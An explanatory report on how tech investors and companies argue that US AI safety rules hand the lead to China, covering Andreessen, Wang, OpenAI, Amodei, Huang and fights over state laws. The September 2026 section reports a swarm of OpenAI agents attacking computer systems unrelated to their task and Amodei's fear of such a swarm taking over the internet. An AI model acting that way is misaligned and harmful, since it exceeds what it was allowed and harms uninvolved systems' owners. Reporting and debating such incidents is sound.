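# Tech industry proponents of the argument that AI safety regulation hands the lead to China

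## What is the argument, and how did Marc Andreessen make it in 2023?

Since 2023, prominent investors, executives and companies in the American artificial intelligence industry have argued that slowing or regulating AI at home would let China take the lead. This report calls that claim the China argument. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and has become a common reply to proposals for AI safety laws in the United States. The host of a Carnegie Endowment discussion on the subject opened by calling it a real dilemma. Business leaders warn that the country will lose a race with China unless it lifts regulation quickly, while others warn that an AI free-for-all would do political, social and economic damage to the United States.

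### The premises

Proponents rarely spell the argument out. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The United States and China are in a race to build the best AI, and the winner gains lasting power.
2. A Chinese win would be far worse than an American one.
3. Safety rules slow American developers.
4. The same rules do not slow Chinese developers.

So American safety rules hand China the lead.

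A proponent needs all four. If the winner gets only a few good years of sales, losing matters little. If an American win and a Chinese win would be about equally bad, Americans have no reason to accept extra danger in order to win. If the rules barely burden developers, they don't give China an advantage, and if Chinese developers faced similar burdens, both sides would slow down together and keep their places. The length of the delay also matters, since a law that delays an American company by two weeks cannot erase a six-month lead.

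In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Graylin, a technology executive, summarized the popular version of the argument: if we slow down, China won't, and authoritarian AI will win, so we must run as fast as possible. He called this "complete BS".

AI safety rules would slow developers by different amounts, so showing that a pause on training frontier models would hand China the lead does not show that a reporting duty would. A pause is the most drastic rule and an extreme form of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, by company choice or by law. Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model, so the delay depends on how long officials take. Liability makes developers pay for harm that their models cause. This could burden developers of open-weight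 models most, because they cannot recall a model once its trained parameters are public for anyone to download, run and modify. Reporting duties, such as publishing a safety plan or telling the government about accidents, mainly take up staff time. Some companies also extend the argument to copyright, which is not a safety rule, saying that Chinese developers will train on whatever they like.

### Andreessen and his stake

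Marc Andreessen made the best-known early version of the argument. He became known in the 1990s as a co-founder of Netscape, whose web browser was the first to reach a wide audience. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young companies. The firm managed more than $40 billion by the time of his Hoover Institution interview after the 2024 election. A year later, The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* described it as the largest American venture capital firm by assets.

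Much of that money is in AI. In a January 2026 episode of The a16z Show, the firm's podcast, Andreessen mentioned backing new model-building companies led by Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, both formerly of OpenAI, and by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. He also sits on the board of Meta, according to Cisco's *Venture & AI*, and Meta builds its own models.

He therefore stands to gain if rules stay light. That is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't refute them. In his essay, he also examines motives, sorting supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in it, and "Bootleggers", who profit from it. He adds that their arguments still deserve an answer on their merits. That seems right, and it applies to investors' arguments too.

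### "Why AI Will Save the World"

The essay appeared on a16z's website in June 2023, when governments were beginning to discuss rules for systems like ChatGPT. A few weeks later, in *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery asked Andreessen why he had written it. He answered that a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington and Brussels, and that he felt he could not let it continue.

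Most of the essay has nothing to do with China. Andreessen begins with the good AI could do, then considers five feared harms and dismisses four of them.

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will kill humanity a category error. He argues that evolution primed animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is "math" and "code" that people build, own and control. It will no more come alive, he says, than a toaster will. He says that people who believe otherwise offer no testable hypothesis, and he compares their movement to an apocalyptic cult. In response to the fear that AI will ruin society with hate speech and misinformation, he draws on his years around social media companies to argue that once a system for restricting speech exists, officials and activists widen it without end.

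Andreessen attributes the fear of mass unemployment to the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. He argues that when machines make goods cheaper, people spend what they save on other things, which someone has to produce. On inequality, he argues that the owner of a technology earns the most by selling it to everyone. His example is Tesla, which started with an expensive sports car and used the money to build cheaper cars.

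The harm Andreessen readily accepts is that criminals, terrorists and hostile states will use AI to do damage. He still rejects restrictions because he thinks they cannot work. Plutonium is hard to get, he argues, but anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and open-source software, and only a world government that monitored every computer could stop them. He would rather prosecute AI-assisted crimes under existing law and use AI for defence, for instance against hackers and biological attacks.

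Andreessen only then turns to China, which he presents as "the single greatest risk of AI". He writes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that system abroad through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and consumer apps such as TikTok. He proposes the strategy he credits to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War, which was to set out to win. He argues that the West should stop letting panics put it on the defensive and should drive AI into its economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can".

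Andreessen then sets out a short plan, which The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarises. In his plan, large AI companies and start-ups should both build aggressively, without government interference. The large companies must not achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulators to serve its own interests, or use false claims of AI risk to win protection as a cartel. Open-source AI should spread without barriers, and governments should work with companies on the risks. The final aim is for the West to dominate AI worldwide.

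Andreessen supports the four premises unevenly. He argues mainly for two of them, that the contest matters and that a Chinese victory would be dark. He mostly takes it for granted that rules would slow American developers, and the only restrictions he describes in any detail are extreme, such as a ban on AI development or airstrikes on data centres. He does not discuss the rules that Chinese developers face.

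### Can a country keep a lead in something that nobody can contain?

Andreessen writes that AI "is like air" and wants open-source models to spread everywhere. He also wants the United States to get ahead and stay there. These aims are in tension, because Chinese developers can use open-source models too.

Thompson asked Andreessen whether supporting open source conflicts with beating China. Andreessen replied that Chinese espionage makes the question moot. He assumes that spies have penetrated every American AI company, perhaps through a contract cleaner with a USB stick, and that China gets a "nightly update" on everything. On that assumption, publishing a model gives China nothing it would not have anyway.

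This defends open source but undermines the argument about the race with China. If China has every American advance by the next morning, the United States has no technical lead to lose through a safety law. Such a law would even slow China somewhat, by slowing the work that China copies. In the same interview, Andreessen was more open to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, above all to China. Chips are physical and easier to track than software. If controls could keep China five years behind, "fair enough", he said, though he expected China to find a way around them eventually.

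Andreessen could draw a better reply from his essay, which is that a lead comes from adoption and continued invention and does not depend on keeping secrets. A country can lose all its secrets and still stay ahead if it invents the next thing first and its companies, hospitals and armed forces put it to use soonest. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, made a related point on The a16z Show in 2026, when he said that the country would be "kind of irrelevant" if it had exquisite models that no one used. On this view, domestic rules matter a great deal because they affect invention and adoption, which spies cannot steal.

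I would call that a real answer if the conclusion stayed the same, but it shifts.

Rules that keep people from using AI become a bigger worry than rules that require a few frontier developers to test their models and report the results. A lead that companies must earn again every few months is also less valuable than lasting power.

Andreessen can consistently claim both that only a world government could stop AI and that an ordinary American law could slow it down. A law binds the visible companies with large data centres, and it can delay them even while copies of their work spread everywhere else.

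### Can a harmless tool decide world power?

In the same essay, Andreessen compares AI to a toaster and predicts that it will become "the control layer for everything in the world". The two claims are compatible, because a tool with no wishes of its own can still give its owners power, as rifles did for armies whose opponents had none. If AI does whatever its owners want, then what matters is who owns it, and the danger from China is the kind of misuse that Andreessen already accepts as a risk, carried out by a state.

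The difficulty is that Andreessen grants this tool so much power. If AI can settle which country dominates the world, then a malfunctioning or stolen system could do damage on a similar scale, whatever it does or does not want. Prosecuting the culprit afterwards would not undo that damage. Thompson asked about accidents of this kind, using the thought experiment of an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips because someone told it to make them. Andreessen answered that a machine clever enough to do that would not be so stupid as to care only about paperclips. Thompson pointed out that Andreessen himself separates intelligence from goals in a similar way, since he expects enormous intelligence with no will of its own. Neither man quite addressed the simpler problem that accidents do not require a will.

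Andreessen denies that AI could slip out of its owners' control, so he also cannot argue, as other proponents can, that a Chinese win would be worse because Chinese developers would be more careless with dangerous systems. His case that it would be worse has to rest on what an authoritarian government would do with AI that it controls.

He also holds the two dangers to different standards of proof. He asks people who fear AI what would falsify their view and how anyone would know that danger was near. When Thompson asked what would change his own mind, he said he would reconsider if an AI began doing devious things on its own initiative, such as building its own chip plants or hiring a hitman. The essay gives no comparable sign that would show whether China is winning.

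### What he has said since

In July 2023 Andreessen said on Joe Rogan's podcast that he could have two conversations with the "exact same person" in Washington (Mollman 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). In one, the government hated the technology companies and wanted to damage them. When China came up, the same person wanted American AI companies to succeed. Thompson had already remarked that the China passage of the essay felt like something that would resonate in Washington. Andreessen may well believe all of the argument, but the change he described is evidence that it persuades officials, not that its premises are true.

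By January 2026 he thought his side had largely won the federal fight over AI regulation. On The a16z Show he said that the policy landscape in Washington had "improved dramatically" once people understood that the US and China were the only two contenders in AI. He gave much of the credit to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open-weight model had surprised the industry a year earlier. He argued that a country can talk about bans only when it has no close competitor.

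Andreessen's attention had moved to the states, where the firm was tracking about 1,200 AI bills. The industry calls differing state laws a patchwork and prefers preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Andreessen said it made no sense to let the states "operate suicidally". But he conceded that a failed 2025 proposal for a moratorium on state AI regulation went too far, partly because it would have kept states from some kinds of regulation that they "really should be able to do".

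In the same interview he was more specific than in 2023 about how rules slow developers. He said the European Union's AI Act had largely killed AI development in Europe and had led Apple and Meta to hold back products there, though he acknowledged that the French developer Mistral was doing very well. He also attacked SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He said it would have made the original developer of an open-source model liable if, years later, someone built the model into a nuclear plant and the plant melted down. These claims concern liability and one large regulatory code, so they do not apply to every safety rule.

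A month later, in The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen* (2026), he told an interviewer from Cisco that the world would end up running on American AI or on Chinese AI. He said this mattered partly because of values, since Chinese developers test their models on Marxism and Xi Jinping Thought, and he wanted his grandchildren "educated by the other kind of model". But he also said open source might win outright, as the free operating system Linux did against its commercial rivals, and leave neither country in charge of the platform. He put the United States ahead "by a bit", with Chinese versions of new advances following about two months later, free or at a third of the cost.

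When asked what worried him most, Andreessen named regulation in the American states first, then regulation in Europe, and then China. In 2023 he had put China first. He probably wouldn't consider this a change of mind, since he thinks regulation is how the United States would lose to China. In June 2026, he still named regulation among the main barriers to progress in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026). By then he had a formal channel for his advice as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CSIS's announcement of that conversation, also titled *Beyond P(doom)* (2026).

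## What did Alexandr Wang and OpenAI argue in 2025, and where do AI companies stand now?

Andreessen wrote for the general public. After Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, others in the industry made the China argument directly to the government and included requests. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, did so the day after the inauguration, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in March.

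### What Wang asked for

Wang co-founded Scale AI in 2016. The company sells AI developers training examples, which hundreds of thousands of contractors around the world produce and label. On 21 January 2025 he ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war", as Albergotti reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (2025).

The advertisement pointed readers to a plan, which Wang set out in a letter on the website of Scale AI. He wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 and no longer were, and he proposed five steps:

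1. **Spending.** Wang wrote that China's government spends about ten times as much as the American government on putting AI to use. He also wrote that leading technology companies put about 60% of their AI investment into computing power, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, while Washington puts roughly 90% into algorithms. He wanted Washington to move towards the companies' split and to outspend China on AI in actual use.
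2. **Workers.** He cited estimates of up to 50 million new jobs and $15.7 trillion in global output by 2030, and asked for a task force to review regulations that affect the AI workforce.
3. **Government data.** Every federal agency should be "AI-ready" by 2027.
4. **Energy.** Within 100 days, the government should launch a plan to produce the cheapest energy in the world.
5. **Safety "without stifling innovation".** Wang favoured separate rules for separate uses of AI, plus testing of frontier models for unforeseen risks. Agencies should look for gaps in existing rules, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards institute, should develop ways to test AI systems.

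The United States could take the first four steps and still pass almost any safety law. The fifth includes the caveat that new rules may be necessary. Wang stated his priorities more bluntly to Albergotti: "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

Wang gave no sources for his spending figures, and the tenfold gap compares only governments. Private companies pay for most American AI, so even if the figure is right, the country as a whole may not be behind. His company, Scale, also stood to gain. It sold data, and he wanted a much larger share of federal AI money to go to data. It already worked for the Defense Department, whose innovation unit chose it in March 2025 to lead Thunderforge, a project that uses AI agents to help plan military operations.

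### Can a country win a race that its rivals will sabotage?

The same month, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google. The paper is hard to reconcile with talk of winning a war.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that if one country came close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, its rivals would fear for their survival, whether the country kept control of the system or lost it. They would therefore try to stop the project, first by spying and cyberattacks and in the extreme by bombing data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It advises against a secret American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because China would notice it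 and respond.

If they are right, nobody can gain lasting power simply by developing AI fastest, and much of the China argument's first premise is wrong. A few months' delay for safety tests also matters less if rivals would sabotage any final push for the lead.

Wang could fairly reply that he never asks for such a sprint in his letter. He asks for power plants, usable government data and wider adoption, and in the paper he and his co-authors also urge the United States to stay competitive, for instance by making more advanced chips at home. A country also needs some strength to deter anyone. The letter's proposals are therefore compatible with the paper, but the slogan "win the AI war" fits badly with it, because a president who took the slogan literally might well start the project that Wang and his co-authors warn against.

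Wang tied the China argument more closely to regulation in April 2025, when he testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He asked Congress for a single federal framework to spare companies a patchwork of state rules. His request was about who writes the rules, and it is consistent with his support for testing. It would weaken safety only if Congress overrode state rules and put little in their place.

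In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for nearly half of Scale and hired Wang to lead its work on superintelligence. Until then, rules for frontier models had affected him mainly through Scale's customers, but at Meta he became responsible for building such models.

### What OpenAI asked for

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI replied to the White House's request for comments on a planned AI Action Plan. The reply, signed by OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), links the China argument to specific laws much more closely than Wang's letter does. In its own summary, OpenAI (2025) said it wanted to neutralise the benefit China might get from American companies "having to comply with overly burdensome state laws".

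Lehane wrote that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and credited China with four advantages. Its government can quickly marshal money, energy and talent, and it can use Belt and Road loans to press other countries into adopting Chinese AI. China also benefits from two forms of what he called arbitrage, because American state laws and copyright rules bind only its competitors.

Lehane argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. Andreessen had left this premise almost unargued, and it has some merit. California can fine a company with offices in San Francisco but has little power over a developer in Hangzhou that publishes an open-weight model. It could still regulate the American businesses that host the model or build products on it. But Lehane did not estimate what compliance would cost. He wrote only that the laws "could"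 impose burdensome requirements that "may" hinder competitiveness.

He did give a number for the patchwork, "781 and counting" AI-related bills introduced in the states that year. Most such bills never become law, and "AI-related" covers far more than safety. OpenAI's request was narrower. It asked for preemption of state rules on "frontier model security" and gave SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, as its example.

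In exchange, companies would cooperate with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would run a single "front door", perhaps by reworking the US AI Safety Institute. Officials could test models on secure premises, check foreign models for back doors and share classified intelligence about threats. Participating companies would get protection from liability and state rules, and an easier path to government contracts. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preempting state rules would take an act of Congress.

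OpenAI proposed that companies could volunteer for federal testing and in return be freed from state rules. There is a good case for federal testing. No state has classified intelligence on foreign hackers or the federal government's knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons, so a federal tester could find dangers that a state regulator would miss. But that doesn't explain why the testing should be optional or why state rules should lapse in return.

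#### Copyright

OpenAI then applied the same reasoning to the books, articles and images used to train AI. American developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and several publishers and authors were suing OpenAI over whether fair use covers AI training. Lehane argued that Chinese developers would use the material regardless of the law, and that if they had free access and American companies did not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

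That is a strong claim about a single input. Lehane himself listed energy, talent, chips and money among the things that decide the contest, and American companies could still pay for licences under copyright law. The passage also shows that the China argument can be made against almost any American law that burdens AI developers, whether the law protects novelists or prevents disasters, because such a law will burden Chinese competitors less.

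#### The proposed ban

OpenAI's wording on Chinese models was more limited than the call for bans described in press reports, including TechCrunch's. It appears in a section on export controls, where OpenAI proposed changes to the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era regulation that sorted countries into three tiers by their access to American chips. (The Trump administration dropped the rule two months later.) For the trusted countries in Tier I, Lehane listed security requirements that could protect American technology in data centres, including a ban on the use of "PRC-produced equipment", such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and of "models that violate user privacy and create security risks".

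The proposed model ban covered the use of models with particular faults in data centres in trusted countries, not all use of Chinese models by Americans. A government that accepted OpenAI's account of DeepSeek would presumably have included DeepSeek in the ban. Elsewhere in the section, OpenAI made a broader request on hardware, asking for coordinated "global bans" on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party.

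### Was DeepSeek "state-controlled"?

Lehane called DeepSeek, whose R1 model had come out that January, "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He presented no evidence for the first two descriptions, which should be assessed separately because a government can own, fund or direct a company without doing the other two.

OpenAI's description of DeepSeek looks wrong about the company's ownership at the time. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money. Chinese corporate records in early 2025 showed him in control, with no known state shareholder.

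Whether DeepSeek was subsidized is harder to judge. Chinese authorities commonly offer technology companies tax breaks and cheap computing, and DeepSeek may have received some of this help, but Lehane named no grant, loan or sum. A subsidy alone would not amount to government control, since the US government has given American chipmakers billions of dollars.

OpenAI's case is strong on the question of legal power. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and DeepSeek's own privacy policy said that it stored users' data in China. Officials could demand that data without owning any shares in the company. The risk depends on how people use the model. Anyone who types into DeepSeek's app sends their words to the company, but a business that runs the downloaded model on its own computers need not send anything.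 The downloaded model could still contain a hidden flaw or a political slant.

The Chinese state was taking an interest in DeepSeek. Liang met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and attended a meeting of business leaders with Xi Jinping in February, and The Information reported in March that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. American officials made more serious allegations after OpenAI's submission. In April the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that DeepSeek sent Americans' data through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. In June an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, but did not publish the evidence. In September NIST's AI centre tested DeepSeek's models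 and found that they repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it compared them with.

This evidence supports the claim that the company was exposed to state orders, and perhaps that it cooperated with the state, but doesn't establish that the government ran it. The difference may hardly matter to a hospital choosing a chatbot. It matters more for the argument that safety regulation hands the lead to China, because a government that really controlled its AI developers could also order them to slow down.

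### The split of September 2026

Eighteen months later, the head of OpenAI publicly agreed that the industry should go more slowly, as Dario Amodei had asked. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI.

Amodei had long combined worry about AI with a hard line on China. He told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that fearing a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed". That December, Anthropic executive Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and that their task now was largely to avoid "squandering" their advantage.

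Amodei (2026) called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

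He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Now they could, and an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
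- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". To protect that lead, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

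By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward". Sam Altman of OpenAI called the attack by his company's agents a "wake-up call", according to a Guardian story quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). None of these remarks commits a company to a particular delay. The investor Michael Burry dismissed the episode as self-serving hype ahead of the companies' stock market listings.

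China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. Arms control partly answers this objection, since rivals have negotiated limits while competing hard, but a country that expects to stay behind has less reason to sign. Another Chinese researcher, Xiao Qian, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so Amodei's hard line on chips also suits his business.

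### Why Huang disagrees

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips for training frontier models. At a conference in San Francisco on 15 September, he advised, "Run as fast as you can." He saw no need for new regulation. He thought a company with doubts about its product should hold it back until it is safe, without begging the government to step in.

Huang had set out his reasons the day before at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, where he also took a call from Trump on speakerphone. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only benefit China. Huang was more measured, praising the courage of an Anthropic whistleblower but saying the panic created a false choice, as The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

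The fullest account of Huang's argument is the Korean-language *젠슨 황, 트럼프와 공개 통화⋯"AI 늦추는 전략은 잘못"* (황, 2026). Huang said that safety comes first, but that nobody has a scientific basis for putting a number on the chance of extinction. He recalled failed forecasts that AI would soon replace radiologists. He said that a laboratory that loses control of a system should treat this as a serious engineering failure, find the cause and improve its monitoring. He regarded the use of AI to build better AI as ordinary progress, since companies test each model before release. He also gave China as a reason for speed, saying that it treats AI as a way to raise productivity and that its many engineers and its factories are helping it catch up fast.

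Much of this makes sense for failures that engineers can study afterwards. It is weaker against Amodei's main worry, because testing before release does not prevent harm that a system causes while its developer is still testing it or using it internally.

Huang had applied the China argument to state laws before. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race, and complained that American states might produce 50 different sets of rules. He soon softened the forecast, saying China was "nanoseconds behind". In Washington that December, he said state-by-state regulation would "drag this industry to a halt" and create a national security concern.

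He also wants to sell chips to China. In May 2025 he called American export controls "a failure" that had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He would rather have the world's developers, including China's, build on American technology and depend on it. This strategy is coherent, and Nvidia would earn a great deal from it. But it is hard to reconcile with the warning that the United States cannot risk losing a few months to safety rules, because good chips could help Chinese developers make up far more time than that. Amodei, by contrast, would deny China the chips and use part of the resulting lead to work on safety.

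### What Amodei has said since

Amodei (2026) accepts part of the China argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposed a federal law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself and powers to set the pace of frontier AI development. He also welcomed a new hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

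Later in the essay, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei took nearly the opposite position on state regulation to OpenAI's in 2025. He wrote that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it should not protect companies from liability. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies to the China argument that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That reply depends on the size of the lead and on whether chip controls work. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

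On the evening of 6 December, Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that he would support a full pause if it was truly global and verifiable, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*. This went a little further than the essay of a week earlier, which had called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. He put the chances at "very low" but added that "we should try", as International Business Times reported in *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He thought a worldwide slowdown was more realistic, through means including national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by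 at least six weeks, without waiting for China or its American competitors.

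## How was the argument used against state AI laws, and did it work?

OpenAI's 2025 request that Congress override state rules was part of a campaign that began in California in 2024. Companies, investors and federal officials used the China argument against one state measure after another, nearly always alongside other objections, so its own effect is hard to isolate.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047, which would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

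In a letter to Wiener on 2 August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models, and that this made it the worst time to impose unproven burdens. The firm also warned that California might lose developers to other states and countries, including China. It gave little support for this second warning. Its examples of companies that had moved or expanded elsewhere were Apple, HP and Tesla, which had gone to places like Texas and North Carolina.

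Most of the 14-page letter makes objections that don't depend on China. The firm argued that the bill would soon apply to start-ups, because it also covered models adapted from a large one using a set amount of computing power. At least three existing models had used that much, up from none 16 months earlier. The firm also objected to fines of 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, and to requiring executives to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury.

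Some of Andreessen Horowitz's public claims were worse than its letter to Wiener. Lovely objected in *Lies and deception* that the firm had described the bill as making developers prove that their models "can't possibly" be used for certain dangerous purposes. The bill required only "reasonable assurance", and its definition of that term did not require full certainty. The firm quoted this definition in its letter, where it complained that the standard was vague.

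OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on 21 August, in a letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He argued that chemical, biological and nuclear dangers are national security matters, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that a clear federal framework would help the country keep its advantage over "countries like China". Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of his bill, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. His criticism was fair, but Kwon was objecting to who would regulate, and that objection applies even to a perfectly drafted state law. The bigger problem for Kwon was that Congress had little to offer in place of the state bill. The three federal bills that he said OpenAI supported dealt with a testing institute, research resources and education, and would not have put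 comparable duties on developers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 without citing China as a reason. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk.

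He worried about curtailing innovation, a concern closely related to the China argument. But he rejected the claim that California has no role in regulating AI's national security implications, a claim close to OpenAI's main point. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He may not have stated every reason for his veto, and several members of Congress had also urged him to veto the bill. Still, nothing in his message indicates that the China argument decided the matter.

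### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025, opponents of state AI laws tried to block them in all fifty states at once. In May, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on such laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems, while allowing laws that made AI easier to build or use. It contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

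Supporters of federal action made competition with China one of their main arguments. In a Senate Commerce Committee document, they wrote that unless Congress acted soon, America was at "serious risk of ceding its dominance in the global AI race to China". They also argued that no single state should set AI rules for the whole country.

Negotiators cut the moratorium from ten years to five to seek a compromise, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025), published that day, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called the vote a major setback in a global race with countries like China.

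Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin of the Senate vote suggests. Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. The compromise collapsed when Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support because she feared for state laws that protect children and musicians. Those concerns have little to do with frontier models. The China argument had helped a very broad proposal advance in Congress, but it didn't persuade senators to give up popular laws on other subjects. NOTUS reported that companies lobbied Congress for a moratorium a second time and failed again.

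### A super PAC enters the fight

The industry had meanwhile begun to organise for elections. In August 2025 it launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. AlbanyCEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) carries the founding announcement, which lists these backers:

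- Andreessen Horowitz
- Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna
- the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale
- Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine.

The group had more than $100 million in commitments. It promised to fight policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority", hold back innovation or keep people from AI's benefits. It would support friendly candidates of both parties in state and federal races, with the 2026 midterms in mind, Fortune (2025) reported.

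The same month, OpenAI (2025) wrote a letter about SB 53, Wiener's milder successor to SB 1047. The company repeated its argument from March that state laws help Chinese companies by burdening only their American rivals. It asked readers to imagine the Space Race if California had hampered its aerospace industry with regulation. It wanted California to align its rules with federal and European standards. Newsom signed SB 53 in September.

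The super PAC Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores was a sponsor of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the state legislature had passed in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment, that version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks and required developers to report safety incidents. In November, the super PAC's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, called the act an example of state laws that would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership". CNBC published the statement in a story that Newsio (2025) reposted.

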